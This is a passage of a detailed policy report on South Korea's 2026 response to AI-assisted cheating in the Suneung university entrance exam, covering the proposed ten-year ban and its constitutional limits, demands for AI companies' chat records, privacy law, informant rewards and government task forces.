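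Comparison with earlier years would not help much either. 고 gives no earlier figures, and the Education Ministry's head of higher and lifelong education policy said the count leaves out ordinary misconduct, such as ignoring the time limits, so an annual total for every kind of cheating would not be comparable. A past count of electronic devices alone would come from years with fewer proctors and no alerts, so a rise in 2026 could just reflect a more thorough search.

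In *President calls for sweeping overhaul of national testing system*, Yi (2026) reported that Prime Minister Han said on 20 November that investigators would analyse suspicious Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals from the test sites to find cases that had gone unnoticed. This will be difficult because many schools are close to homes, so a signal might come from a neighbour's living room, and even a signal from inside the building does not identify who had the device. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a seized phone or an AI company's records, to connect a signal to a candidate.

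A committee of the ministry and KICE was to decide the penalties for candidates whom proctors caught, based on the seriousness of each case. Choi Eun-ok promised that the committee would finish its work, including appeals, before the results came out on 11 December.

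## The ten-year ban and expulsion from university

The promised ten-year ban, and its application to the 19 November exam, depended on amending the Higher Education Act, which governs universities and admissions. Lengthening the ban required only enough votes, but backdating it was harder to defend. On 17 November, within hours of the government's announcement, Yonhap had listed backdating among the points in dispute.

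### From one year to ten

Kim Min-seok said on the Democratic Party's YouTube channel on 17 November that people who cheated in national exams faced a five-year ban, while those who cheated in the Suneung missed only the following year's exam. He wanted to ban all of them for up to ten years, according to The Korea Herald's *Ruling party leader says will push for 10-year exam ban* (2026). The maximum ban would therefore rise from one year to ten for the Suneung, and from five years to ten for other state exams, such as the one for tax accountants. The Higher Education Act amendment deals with university admissions, so the longer bans Kim wanted for licensing exams would need other laws.

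Kim argued that a ten-year ban would effectively take away the chance to sit the exam for good, and so deter cheating. The ban would be close to permanent in practice, because a candidate who cheated at 18 in November 2026 could not sit the Suneung again until the age of 29. But it would not shut anyone out of higher education completely, because Korean universities fill most of their places through early admissions, and some of those routes rely on school records and require no Suneung score.

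Whether the ban would deter anyone also depends on how likely candidates think they are to get caught. Someone who expects to get past the proctors has little reason to care how long the ban is. The tax accountant exam already carried a five-year ban, and its top scorer cheated anyway, though one case doesn't prove much because nobody can count the people the five-year ban deterred.

### What counts as serious cheating

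The education committee of the National Assembly passed the amendment on 2 December. It grades cheating by seriousness, and the regional newspaper Busan Ilbo gives the fullest account of the grades:

| Grade | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Using an electronic or communication device during the exam to photograph or send questions or answers, or to exchange information needed for an answer, including information from AI | Result void, ten-year ban |
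| Serious | Sitting the exam for someone else, or having someone else sit it | Result void, ten-year ban |
| Serious | Leaking questions before their release, or obtaining or using leaked questions | Result void, ten-year ban |
| Serious | Comparable acts that a presidential decree will list | Result void, ten-year ban |
| Ordinary | Merely possessing a communication device, and similar cheating | Result void, one-year ban |
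| Minor | Disobeying a proctor and other minor acts that a presidential decree will list | Result void |

A presidential decree is a set of detailed rules that the government can issue without another vote in the Assembly, so the government would still partly decide what separates the grades.

The rule on devices is new, and a candidate can break it without using AI. Sending the questions to a friend is the same offence as sending them to a chatbot. Under the wording Busan Ilbo reported, photographing the paper would by itself break the rule, so the Seoul candidate who did that on 19 November would face the ten-year ban whatever the photo was for. The two candidates who used phones in the toilets are harder to classify, because looking up an answer there would clearly be serious cheating, but calling a parent might not be.

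Whether a candidate is banned for ten years or one can depend on whether investigators prove that the candidate used a device or only had one. 박 (2026), in *AI 수능 부정 ‘10년 응시 제한’ 3주 내 입법해야 가능?*, named proof of intent as one of the authorities' main problems after the exam. The ministry counted the Gyeonggi candidate with a miniature camera and wireless earphones as a case of use, but if investigators found no pictures or messages, the candidate could argue for the one-year ban. That would be odd, because hardly anyone brings a hidden camera to an exam by mistake, as they might a phone. The government could address this by listing possession of a concealed camera among the comparable acts in the decree.

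The decree will also have to cover candidates who refuse an inspection. Under its October instructions, KICE could treat such a refusal as serious misconduct, but under the amendment disobeying a proctor is normally a minor offence for which the candidate loses only the result. Unless the decree makes an exception, a candidate hiding a device would be punished less for refusing the inspection than for being caught with it.

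For ordinary possession, the amendment looks stricter than the rules candidates read before the exam. 조 described the one-year ban for possession as the treatment for existing kinds of cheating. But under KICE's October instructions, candidates who brought in a device without wearing it lost only their result. On 19 November, 106 of the 111 cases involved no known use of the device. Unless the government treats forgotten phones as minor cases, many of those candidates could face a ban that the instructions didn't mention, and the one-year ban could affect far more people than the ten-year one.

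The list of serious cheating does not include looking at a neighbour's answers, so this would presumably lead to a one-year ban. The distinction makes some sense, since a glance usually can't supply the answers to a whole paper, as a device can.

The amendment also extends the rules to universities' own entrance tests, 조 reported, and a case at Hanyang University showed why lawmakers might want this. On 29 November police arrested a man in his twenties at the university's essay exam. He had filmed the questions with a miniature camera and connected its storage device to a phone he had hidden in a toilet. He used ChatGPT to work out the answers, memorised them and went back to write them down. According to Busan Ilbo, he later told prosecutors that he had also cheated in essay exams at Sungkyunkwan University and for Gachon University's pharmacy school, and that he had copied the method of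 the top scorer in the tax accountant exam.

He would easily fit the definition of serious cheating, but it is unclear from the published descriptions of the amendment how many universities' tests his ten-year ban would cover. The ban would be severe if it covered every university, but only a minor inconvenience if it covered one. In October, the University of Seoul excluded a candidate from its own exams only.

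### How the ban would work in practice

The ban begins in the year after the exam and lasts ten years. These three examples assume that the amendment becomes law in the form the subcommittee approved:

- **A camera on 19 November 2026.** A proctor catches a candidate using a miniature camera to get answers from AI. The result is void and the ban runs from 2027 to 2036, which covers ten Suneungs. The candidate can sit the next one in November 2037 and start university in 2038. Under the old one-year ban, the candidate could have returned in November 2028.
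- **A forgotten phone on 19 November 2026.** The emergency alert reveals a phone in a candidate's bag, and nobody finds any sign that the candidate used it. The result is void and the ban covers 2027 alone. The candidate can return in November 2028.
- **An earlier exam.** A student cheats with AI in the Suneung of November 2024, and investigators find out in January 2027. The ban runs from 2025 to 2034. Two of those years have already passed, so the student misses eight more Suneungs and can sit the one in November 2035.

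Oddly, under the plan, the longer someone escapes detection, the less of the ban they would serve. For the Suneung of November 2016, the ten years would have run from 2017 to 2026, so someone caught in 2027 would have no ban left to serve. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting from the date of discovery, but that would make the penalty for old cheating heavier and harder to justify.

A student already at university may never want to sit the Suneung again. For someone like the anonymous writer who claimed to have got into medical school by cheating, expulsion would matter much more than an exam ban.

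### The constitutional problem with backdating

Applying the longer ban to people who cheated in the exam of 19 November is retroactive, because they finished the exam before the Assembly passed any new law. Extending it to people who cheated in 2024 or 2025 goes further, because the government had not yet announced a longer ban when they cheated.

Article 13 of South Korea's constitution bars the state from prosecuting people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and from using retroactive legislation to restrict political rights or take away property. An exam ban does not fit neatly under either rule, because it is an administrative penalty and the chance to sit an exam is not a political right or property.

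The question remains open because the Constitutional Court also protects people's reliance on existing law as part of the rule of law. The Court usually allows new rules for a continuing situation if the public benefit outweighs the harm to people who relied on the old law. New consequences for completed events are unconstitutional in principle, but the Court makes exceptions if people could have foreseen the change, if the old legal position was too uncertain to rely on, if the loss is slight, or if the public interest is overwhelming. In 2011 it relied on such exceptions to uphold a law confiscating property that collaborators had acquired under Japanese colonial rule.

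Cheating in an exam that has ended looks like a completed event, so the government would probably need one of the exceptions. For the exam of 19 November, it can point out that the prime minister and the chair of the ruling party both announced the ten-year ban in the two days before the exam, and that the news was widely reported. Candidates could avoid the penalty by not cheating, and the law seems to have little reason to protect someone who planned to cheat expecting only a one-year ban.

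One weakness in this argument is that the warnings were only political promises, and on 18 November nobody could have read the final definition of serious cheating because it did not exist yet. The warnings are also less useful against a candidate with a forgotten phone, since they were about serious cheating. For the 2024 and 2025 exams, the government could not rely on them at all and would have to argue that the public interest in fair admissions was strong enough by itself, which is much harder.

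According to Busan Ilbo, the amendment would apply the new penalties to cheating discovered from 19 November 2026 onwards. Using the date of discovery may help with drafting, but the penalties could still apply to cheating that took place earlier. The Constitutional Court ruled on a similar arrangement in 2017. The Assembly had raised the minimum time that people who failed to pay large fines must spend in a workhouse, and had applied the increase to everyone charged after the change, including people who had committed their offences earlier. The Court struck down that part of the law because detention in a workhouse was in substance a punishment.

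The government could reply that an exam ban is different, since it restricts a person much less than detention does. It could also cite the Court's 2012 decision to allow electronic ankle monitors for sex offenders sentenced before the monitoring law took effect, which the Court justified by treating monitoring as a protective measure and not a punishment. But Kim had defended the ten years mainly as a deterrent, which would weaken the government's case by making the ban sound more like a punishment than a way of protecting the exam. The Court would probably still treat the ban as an administrative penalty.

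Even without backdating, ten years might be too long. Under Article 37 of the constitution, a law may restrict people's rights only as far as necessary. 강 (2026), in *수능 부정행위 '10년 응시 제한' 딜레마⋯소급 적용에 위헌 논란 [AI 커닝 후폭풍]*, reported the view among lawyers that a ten-year ban was excessive and could breach this principle. A 2016 decision gives this view some support. The Court rejected a ten-year ban on sex offenders working in medical institutions, objecting that the law imposed the same period on everyone regardless of the danger each person posed.

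The comparison is imperfect because the medical ban took away people's work in their profession, while someone who cannot sit the Suneung can still get a job or try some other routes into university. The amendment also has lighter penalties for less serious cheating, but every serious case gets the same ten years, whether a candidate looked up one answer or sold a leaked paper to hundreds of people. Kim had spoken of a ban of "up to" ten years, which would have been easier to defend because the authorities could have matched the length to the case.

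### The ministry's answer

Lee Hye-sook of the Education Ministry had argued that a clear basis in law and a precise definition of who the ban covered would reduce the constitutional risk considerably. Both would help. In 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled against education offices that had barred people from retaking a school equivalency exam they had already passed, partly because the restriction lacked a proper basis in statute. A ten-year ban introduced through the ministry's own regulations would have invited the same objection.

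An explicit clause is also necessary because, under the General Act on Public Administration, the authorities normally punish a violation according to the law in force when it took place, unless a law specifically provides otherwise. The Assembly can make such an exception for the Suneung, but it cannot exempt the law from the constitution in the same way, so even a clearly worded law could be challenged for its retroactive effect. Lee Hye-sook's answer therefore dealt better with how to write the law than with whether the Assembly should backdate it.

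Time was also short. 박 asked in a headline whether the Assembly would have to legislate within three weeks for the ban to apply. Three weeks from the exam was 10 December, the day before the results, and the ministry had promised to settle the penalties by then. Imposing the ban later might have avoided this deadline, but the lawyers in 강's report thought a delay would not end the dispute over retroactivity. On 23 November the ministry was still taking legal advice and working out how to apply the ban.

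Delaying the decision on the ban would at least solve the practical problem. The ministry needed to void a cheat's result before universities used it, but a ban would have no effect until registration for the 2027 exam the following summer. The ministry could therefore void the result at once and decide on the ban after the law took effect. It should avoid imposing a one-year ban in December and replacing it with a ten-year ban later, because the candidate could then object to a second penalty for the same act, as well as to the backdating.

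Few people were likely to receive the longer ban for the exam of 19 November. The ministry had found only five cases of use, although investigators might discover more. The ruling bloc was accepting a considerable legal risk to add nine years to the bans of perhaps five known candidates. It did so because it had promised frightened families that the new penalty would apply to this exam. But if one of those candidates won in court, the ruling would embarrass the government far more than a one-year ban would have.

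### The bill in the National Assembly

Han Jeong-ae and Baek Seung-ah were among the Democratic Party lawmakers who had introduced bills for a ten-year ban. On 24 November the party's floor leader, Han Byung-do, promised to pass the change during the Assembly's regular session, which was due to end on 9 December, iNews24 reported. Under his timetable, the education committee would take up the bills on 27 November and its subcommittee would examine them on 30 November.

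The subcommittee, chaired by Ko Min-jung, approved the amendment on schedule on 30 November. According to 조, the amendment applied the new penalties from the day of the 2026 exam, and also allowed them for earlier exams if the cheating came to light after 19 November. The subcommittee left the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to check whether penalizing cheating in earlier exams was consistent with the rest of the law. It also added a clause on legal help for proctors, except those who had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

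The full education committee approved the amendment two days later without resolving the ban's main constitutional problem, its backdating. The Korea Herald and Busan Ilbo both reported that the judiciary committee would consider that issue. The education committee was only partly avoiding the decision, since such checks are the judiciary committee's job, but it left that committee with a politically awkward choice a week before the session was due to end.

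The judiciary committee could have kept the backdated penalty for the 2026 exam and dropped it for earlier exams. The ruling bloc would then have kept its promise to this year's candidates and given up the part that was hardest to defend. But this would have weakened the investigation of past cheating, because anyone found to have cheated in earlier years would have faced only the old exam ban.

The committee approved the bill at a full meeting on 8 December, Newspim reported that evening. 이데일리's *수능 부정행위 적발되면 최대 10년 응시 제한…AI 활용도 포함* (2026) described a ban of up to ten years and said the punishable methods explicitly include AI. Both reports opened with the longer ban rather than the backdating, so the vote alone does not prove that the committee agreed to apply the bill to earlier exams.

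The bill still had to pass the full Assembly, after which the president normally has 15 days to promulgate it or send it back. On the evening of 8 December the ten-year ban was close to becoming law, but a candidate who had cheated on 19 November was still subject to the old ban.

### Expulsion and limits on readmission

iNews24 reported that the ruling bloc also promised a law to expel students whose cheating was discovered later and to limit their readmission. Without such a law, a student who cheated their way into university could be banned from the exam for ten years and still attend lectures.

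The Higher Education Act already required universities to cancel the admission of a student who used forged documents or had someone else sit a test. Lee reported in *Admission Officers Prohibited from Private Tutoring and Teaching for 3 Years* that in March 2020 the Education Ministry announced changes that also covered cheating in universities' own tests, such as essay exams. A university that discovers cheating like the Hanyang candidate's after term has begun would therefore have good grounds for withdrawing the place.

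Cheating in the Suneung is less straightforward because the university did not run the exam. Once the authorities void the result, a student admitted on that score no longer has the marks that justified the place. That is a strong reason to cancel the admission, but the university still has to act, and the student may take it to court. As Lee Hye-sook pointed out, discipline for causing a public scandal depends on each university's own rules. Students at different universities could therefore do the same thing and only some of them lose their places, much as the University of Seoul and Yonsei punished the use of smart glasses differently in October. A common legal rule would prevent this inconsistency.

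Cancelling admission also differs from expulsion, although politicians used the terms almost interchangeably. Cancellation means the student should never have been admitted, so it can undo credits and perhaps even a degree, while expulsion ends enrolment from that point on. Readmission usually lets a former student return to the same university without competing for a place again, and a limit on it would block that route. It would not necessarily stop an expelled student from applying elsewhere as a new candidate, which is where the exam ban would matter.

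Cancelling admission is the more fitting penalty for someone who got a place through cheating, since it takes away what the person gained. It may also be easier to defend for past exams. A university that applies a rule it already had when the student entered does not need a retroactive law and can revoke the place without calling the decision a new punishment. If the Assembly passed a law requiring universities to expel past cheats, it would face the same objections as the backdated exam ban, with more at stake for a student several years into a degree.

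It is harder to decide whether to expel a student who entered one university honestly and later cheated in the Suneung to move to a better one. Voiding the later result would stop the move but not affect the original place. Expelling the student from the first university would be a further penalty for misconduct in an outside exam. Some university rules may allow this, but a national law would need to make clear whether it covered such students.

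By early December the promise of expulsion had progressed less than the exam ban. 조, Busan Ilbo and The Korea Herald all described the amendment's penalties without mentioning expulsion or limits on readmission, so these were probably not in the text that the education committee passed. A voided Suneung result would give universities a better reason to withdraw a place, but the ruling bloc would still need a separate provision to require it.

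## Records from AI companies and a reward for informants

Both proposals came from a message President Lee posted on X from Manila on 17 November. He wrote that AI companies had agreed to supply every case in which someone photographed the question paper during the exam and asked about it. He had also ordered a law requiring companies to hand over illicit requests for exam answers whenever the government asked. He wanted informants to receive a reward of at least 100 million won, about two years' pay for an average employee. 서 (2026), in *李대통령, AI 활용 입시부정에 ‘전시 수준 대응’ 지시…1억원 포상제 도입 검토*, quotes the message at length, including a warning to would-be cheats not to ruin their lives by trying their luck.

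### What companies would have to hand over

That afternoon, Prime Minister Han had already said the government would work with global technology companies on follow-up investigations, The Korea Times reported. Lee added the legal duty, and his wording covers requests for answers, starting with this year's exam. This wording supports the Korean accounts of the duty over Son's account, in which companies would disclose responses.

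The difference could matter for punishment. Photographing or sending the questions alone counts as serious cheating under the ten-year ban, so a record of the request might be enough proof. Lee described the criminal offence as asking AI for an answer and then submitting it, which he said could bring up to five years in prison for obstructing official duties or business. To prove that, investigators would also want the system's reply and the answer the candidate wrote down.

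It is also unclear which exams the duty would cover. Son mentions only this year's Suneung, but Herald Business, a Korean-language sister paper of The Korea Herald, reported that Lee had told officials on 17 November to pursue a law requiring global technology companies to supply records for state qualification exams as well. A duty limited to the Suneung would not cover another case like the tax accountant's.

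Lee's promise also implies a broader search than the science ministry's plan. To find every case in which someone photographed the paper, a company would have to compare the exam questions with everything its users in South Korea sent that day. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, said on 17 November that the records would still exist after the exam, so if investigators could identify a cheat, they could examine that person's records. Herald Business expected the inquiry to begin with candidates whom proctors had caught with devices or whose communications records looked suspicious.

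A search of all users could find cheats nobody suspected, and the tax accountant case had shown how badly the authorities needed this. But it would mean going through the private chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the exam. Starting from a suspect is much easier to justify, though it would probably miss a careful cheat with ordinary marks.

### How investigators would trace a cheat

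The government presented tracing as its alternative to cutting off communications at the test sites, according to ZDNet Korea. No single record would be enough, because each shows only part of what happened:

| Record | Who has it | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and internet logs | Telecoms companies | When a phone connected, and to whom or what | What the user asked, and who was holding the phone |
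| Chats and uploaded images | AI companies | The question, the reply, the time and the account | Who was using the account |
| The device itself | The candidate, until police seize it | Photos, apps and saved chats | Nothing at all if the candidate has thrown it away |
| Answer sheet | Education authorities | Whether the answers match the AI's | Whether the candidate knew them anyway |

Investigators first need a reason to look into a particular candidate. The 111 device cases provide some suspects, although Herald Business noted that nobody had yet confirmed whether any of them had used AI. The government also planned to look at suspects' exam scores and events in the exam room, according to Financial News. A sudden jump in marks is weak evidence on its own, because most repeat candidates had presumably spent months trying to raise their marks.

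Investigators could also check the time of the request. The Korean paper runs from 8:40 to 10:00 am, when hardly anyone outside the test sites has the questions, so a photograph of it sent to a chatbot at 9:15 am is very suspicious. One sent that evening is not, because KICE publishes the papers on the day and by then teachers, tutors and curious parents are trying the questions on AI systems. Investigators would also have to allow for a later finish for some candidates with disabilities, who get extra time.

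The company then has to find the exam questions among its stored chats. No two photographs of a page are identical, so it would need software that reads the text in each image. A picture showing the layout and question numbers would be a strong match. Typed text is harder to match because the Korean paper reprints poems and passages from novels, and a younger pupil at home could innocently ask about the same poem that morning. A cheat could also type only the numbers from a maths problem, which would leave very little to search for.

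All of this assumes that the company still has the chat. Herald Business pointed out that companies may store records in different ways and for different periods, and users can often delete conversations themselves. Financial News noted that if the AI runs on the device, there may be no record at an outside company, and investigators would have to examine the device. The same problem arises if a friend runs a downloadable model on a computer at home. On the morning of the exam, Financial News ran a headline warning that AI records do not get erased, which was useful as a deterrent but overstated.

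Linking an account to a candidate may be the hardest part. The AI company might have an email address, a phone number or payment details for the account, and it may know the internet address the request came from. A telecoms company could help connect that address to a subscriber. But the candidate might have borrowed the account or used a phone in someone else's name. If a friend outside the school received the photograph and put the question to a chatbot, the records would lead to the friend. Some apps and gadgets also send questions to an AI company through their maker's own account, so investigators would have to ask the maker which customer sent the request.

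Finally, investigators have to show that the candidate used the answer. They could compare the AI's replies with the answer sheet, but a good candidate and a good model will mostly give the same right answers. An unusual mistake that appears in both would be much stronger evidence, but such mistakes will become rarer as AI improves. Herald Business reported that AI models released before this year's tax accountant exam had scored 100 on its accounting paper from the question sheet alone.

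The Seoul candidate who photographed the question paper would be a relatively easy case because investigators already know whom to ask and what device to examine. An AI company's records could confirm what happened to the photograph. They would be much less useful against a candidate who used smart glasses and a borrowed account without being noticed by a proctor. The company might have to search every user's uploads, and even that might reveal only the account owner's email address.

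### How long the logs last

Telecoms companies have to keep internet logs for three months. *정부, 인터넷 로그기록 보관 1년 연장 검토* (정, 2026) reported on 30 November that the science ministry was considering extending this to a year to give investigators more time to gather evidence. The ministry was looking at the enforcement decree of the Protection of Communications Secrets Act, which the government can change without a vote in the National Assembly.

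For the exam of 19 November 2026, the three-month period ends in February 2027. That is enough time to investigate candidates whom proctors caught, but not those whom a classmate reports in the spring. The government's inquiry also covers the Suneung of November 2025, and the Education Ministry has told regional education offices to keep that year's question papers and answer sheets until further notice, according to the technology daily Electronic Times. The three-month period for that exam had already ended in February 2026. Extending the period would not recover logs that companies have already deleted, so for the 2025 exam investigators may depend mainly on what AI companies and users happen to have kept.

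A longer retention period would affect every internet user. 정 noted concerns about leaks and the burden of storing so much personal data. Those concerns are reasonable because hackers took SIM card data on some 23 million customers of SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, in 2025. Keeping everyone's logs for four times as long is excessive for catching a small number of exam cheats, especially as the logs do not contain the questions anyone asked. To preserve evidence from one exam day, the government could ask companies to keep only that day's logs.

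### Privacy law and warrants

A minister's request alone does not allow an AI company to hand over its users' chats. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, the company generally needs the user's consent or another legal basis before it gives personal data to anyone else. The act's exception for criminal investigations applies only to data shared by public bodies. The Protection of Communications Secrets Act requires investigators to get a court's permission to obtain phone and internet logs. To obtain the content of stored messages, they normally need a search warrant, which a judge issues at a prosecutor's request.

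The Education Ministry cannot apply for such a warrant itself, but it can refer a case to the police, and the offences Lee named are serious enough for a criminal investigation. The police would still have to explain why they suspected a particular person and why the records were relevant, so a general suspicion that someone in South Korea had cheated would be a poor basis for searching all of a company's chats.

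The most important question about Lee's proposed law is whether a judge would still have to approve each request. Lee and Lim both spoke of companies supplying records when "the government" asked, which could mean a ministry acting alone. A law allowing that could be challenged under the constitution's protections for privacy and the secrecy of communications. In 2018, after investigators had obtained the phone records of everybody near a political party's event, the Constitutional Court found that the law made such requests too easy and told the Assembly to change it. A demand for every chat containing an exam question would raise a similar and perhaps stronger objection, because chats reveal far more than a list of phone numbers.

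A narrower law could apply only when there is a suspect, limit the search to exam hours and leave the decision to a judge. It would be much safer, although it might add little to the warrants that already exist. It could usefully also require companies to save the relevant chats as soon as the authorities asked, but hand them over only once a judge agreed. That would keep the chats from being deleted without giving a ministry free access to private conversations.

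Bypassing the proper procedure could also damage the government's cases, because Korean courts exclude evidence that investigators obtain that way. If a company handed over a candidate's chats based on an informal promise, the candidate's lawyer would have an obvious argument for excluding them. The ministry might still try to use the chats when deciding on an exam ban, but the candidate could challenge that decision too.

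### Foreign companies

Many of the chatbots a candidate might use belong to American companies. Financial News named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and said that global companies have strict standards for releasing data. The paper added that even a company willing to cooperate would not necessarily volunteer a particular user's conversations, because it would have to consider whether it needed a court warrant and whether the request met its own rules.

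US law is a further complication because it generally prevents communications providers from giving the content of messages directly to a foreign government unless the two governments have a special agreement. Without one, Korean investigators have to ask the US authorities for help under a treaty, which can take months. It is less clear how far these rules apply to chatbot conversations, but a cautious company would probably want a formal order before releasing any.

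South Korea has some influence over foreign companies. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI providers to appoint a representative in the country, so the government would know where to send a demand. It could also fine a company that refused. But the National Assembly cannot change American law, and a company that faced contradictory orders would still be disputing them in court long after the Suneung results came out.

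The police can sometimes get chat records without going through the company. In 2017 the Supreme Court accepted that investigators with a warrant could log in to a suspect's foreign email account using a password they had lawfully obtained. The same approach might work for a chatbot account. It would be especially useful for Chinese AI services, which Financial News understood to be outside the government's arrangement with the four companies. However, the police would need to have identified a suspect, and the chat would still have to exist.

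### What the four companies promised

The science ministry said on 17 November that global AI companies had promised active help with records of images taken during the exam and records created when AI systems analysed those images in the cloud, Herald Business reported. 이데일리's *챗GPT로 수능 풀면 사후 적발?* (2026) reports the government's reasoning that AI and communications records from exam hours could expose cheating that proctors had missed. Bae said there were four companies, as did Park Sung-joon after the ruling bloc's meeting the next day.

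Herald Business said the ministry had reportedly signed an agreement with the companies to share information after the exam. Financial News said that neither the scope of the cooperation nor the method of supplying data was public. All these descriptions of the promise come from the government and the ruling party, and the reports by Herald Business, Financial News and 한 quote none of the companies.

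Lee said the companies would supply "every" case, but this probably overstates what they accepted. A company could easily agree to answer lawful requests about named suspects. Agreeing to search all its users' images for a foreign government would be very unusual, and four companies are unlikely to have done so in the two days after the tax accountant's confession.

On 20 November, after the exam, Lee told his senior aides to make sure that officials pursued suspected cases to the end with the companies' help. A science ministry official, asked that day about the follow-up, had nothing to add to the official announcements. Two days later Electronic Times reported that the government would work with AI companies to look for exam papers uploaded during exam hours, and that suspicious cases could go to the police. These accounts describe a plan but do not establish that any company had received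 a formal request or supplied any records.

It is also unclear whether anyone had introduced legislation for the AI-records duty by early December. Newspim reported on 28 November that both main parties were moving quickly on laws against AI cheating, in state qualification exams as well as the Suneung, but the bills it said the education committee was examining dealt with heavier penalties for cheats. The Higher Education Act amendment reportedly covers candidates, university tests and proctors, so the AI-records duty would probably need a separate bill or a later addition.

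The idea had some support across party lines. On the morning of 18 November, Park Jeong-hun, a People Power Party lawmaker, said he would introduce his own Higher Education Act amendment to make cooperation with AI companies mandatory, according to Electronic Times. He also wanted to allow signal jamming inside test sites. He urged the government to ask Google and other companies to stop their AI systems from solving Suneung questions during the next day's exam.

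Blocking answers has a clear advantage over tracing them because it works before a cheat gains anything and does not require identifying users. Several Chinese AI companies did something similar in June 2025, when they switched off photo recognition during China's university entrance exam. Blocking also takes the feature away from everyone else for those hours, and candidates could still use a service that had not joined in. Even so, asking companies to refuse photographs of exam papers for one day a year would intrude on privacy much less than asking them to search stored chats afterwards.

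The threat of tracing may have deterred some cheating even if AI companies never hand over any records. An industry source told Financial News that the announcement alone would discourage some cheating, but that stopping it completely was practically impossible. A candidate deciding whether to risk a hidden phone would not know how long a company kept its chats. The deterrent will weaken if a year passes without investigators using the records to catch anyone.

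### The reward for informants

Lee's first message limited the reward to reports of cheating with high-tech equipment, and the amount would rise with the number of cheaters involved. Anyone who reported cheating they had taken part in would have their punishment reduced or waived.

Lee returned to the subject on 21 November, evidently because some people had taken 100 million won to be the maximum. He wrote that it was the minimum for each case, 김 (2026) reported in *李 "수능 부정행위 포상금 '최소 1억'⋯가담자 수만큼 가산*. A cheat who confessed and reported accomplices would get the full reward as well as a lighter punishment. This time he wrote of cheating in the Suneung without limiting the offer to high-tech equipment. 이 (2026), in *李 “수능 부정 신고 포상, 1건당 최소 1억…행위자 수만큼 가산*, also quotes Lee as calling such cheating no less serious a crime than corruption by public officials.

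The opposition criticised the reward. When reporters raised this on 18 November, Park Sung-joon replied that the president had suggested it because the situation was so grave, and that the opposition should offer alternatives to ease the public's anxiety, iNews24 reported. Park explained why Lee wanted to act but did little to defend the reward itself. He did not say why 100 million won was the right amount or how the government would deal with false reports.

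There is a reasonable case for paying informants, because cheats are hard to catch from outside and somebody close to them may have seen the camera or heard them boast. A report could also identify a suspect, which investigators need before they can ask for records. South Korea already pays for information about other offences. The National Tax Service has offered as much as 4 billion won for reports of tax evasion, and the election authorities up to 500 million won for reports of election crimes, so 100 million won is not unusually large by comparison.

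The comparison with tax is of limited help, though. Tax informants are paid according to how much money the state recovers, so that money covers the rewards and worthless tips earn nothing. Catching an exam cheat brings in no money, so the government would need a budget for the rewards and a way to decide how much each report deserved, especially as Lee set a high minimum and no maximum.

AI may also have made informants less useful. In the Suneung of November 2004, groups of students in Gwangju sent one another answers by mobile phone, and a scheme like that involves many people who might report it. A candidate who gets answers from a chatbot does not need other students to supply them. A relative who lent an account or a seller who explained how to use the equipment may still know about the cheating, but if the candidate works alone and tells nobody, there is no informant to claim the reward.

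Lee's offer could work well where there are accomplices, because each would have a reason to confess before the others. But under the terms in Lee's second message, someone who sold a candidate a hidden camera, helped with the answers and then reported the candidate could receive a lighter punishment and at least 100 million won, possibly more than the candidate had paid for the help. Korean competition law has a similar problem with companies that confess to price-fixing, and it denies leniency to a company that forced others to take part. An exam reward would need a comparable exception for organisers and people who cheat for money.

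The reward could also encourage false reports. Even without one, suspicion had driven the runner-up in the tax accountant exam to defend himself in public. With 100 million won on offer, people might report a classmate just for an unexpectedly good result. Deliberately making a false accusation to get someone punished is already a crime in South Korea, but that does not deter people who believe a weak rumour. Paying only after investigators have confirmed the cheating would discourage guesses, but an innocent candidate could still spend weeks under suspicion during university admissions.

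From 2009 the Education Ministry paid people to report private tutoring businesses that broke the rules, and some informants made a living from it. Those informants could photograph a price list or check a closing time, but outsiders cannot easily check how a candidate answered an exam question. Similar rewards for reporting cheating on the Suneung might therefore produce many more accusations than usable evidence. The ministry's six-person team for suspected cheating would have to sort through the accusations.

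By 21 November, Lee was backing the reward as if its terms were settled, but its legal form was still unclear and the ruling bloc had promised only a review. In the message as 김 quotes it, Lee does not say which agency would pay, where the money would come from or when the scheme would begin. Someone who knew about cheating on 19 November could report it but could not yet count on receiving the 100 million won.

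## The task forces and the wider review of state exams

On 18 November the ruling bloc promised one government task force on the Suneung and all other state exams, and one special committee inside the Democratic Party. By 3 December at least seven bodies were working on exam cheating, several of them with similar names:

| Body | Led by | Start | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential office's emergency task force | Lim Kwang-hyun, chief of staff | 16 November | The Suneung first, then long-term reform of all state exams |
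| Labour Ministry's task force | The vice minister | 19 November | Licensing exams |
| Government task force on Suneung cheating | Prime Minister Han | 20 November | Cheating in this year's Suneung |
| Government task force on the fairness of state exams | Prime Minister Han | 24 November | Licensing exams, the Suneung and recruitment exams |
| Democratic Party floor task force | Ko Min-jung | Announced 24 November | The Higher Education Act amendment first, then other exams |
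| Democratic Party special committee | Kim Jeong-ho | 3 December | Cheating across all state exams |
| Personnel Ministry's group of ministries | Vice minister Kim Sung-hoon | 3 December | Civil service exams |

### The government's task forces

The review of other exams began before the ruling bloc met. On 15 November, hours after the top scorer in the tax accountant exam confessed, the presidential office decided to check every national licensing exam for suspected cheating, iNews24 reported. The office's own task force met the next day. 문 (2026) reports in *靑, 'AI 부정행위 비상 대응 TF' 구성…수능일까지 비상 근무* that this task force would stay in place after the Suneung and discuss long-term reform of state exams.

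The ruling bloc had promised one task force at the meeting, but the prime minister ended up with two. On the evening of 18 November, the government announced a task force on Suneung cheating that would start work the day after the exam (이, 2026, *정부 "수능 부정행위 신고하면 최대 1억원"…수능 다음날 총리주재 범정부 TF 가동*). At its first meeting, Han said a separate group would prepare reforms for state exams in general, and she chaired that group's first meeting on 24 November. Splitting the work made sense because the penalties for this year's Suneung were urgent, while reforming state exams could take years.

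On 25 November Lim Kwang-hyun received a report on 844 exams controlled by various ministries. He told the presidential task force to keep monitoring the ministries' groups and to settle any disputes over budgets, staffing or legislation that they could not resolve themselves, 문 reported. The groups needed a coordinator because responsibility for a single exam can be spread across several agencies. In the tax accountant case, an agency under the Labour Ministry ran the exam and the National Tax Service voided the result.

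### The Democratic Party's two groups

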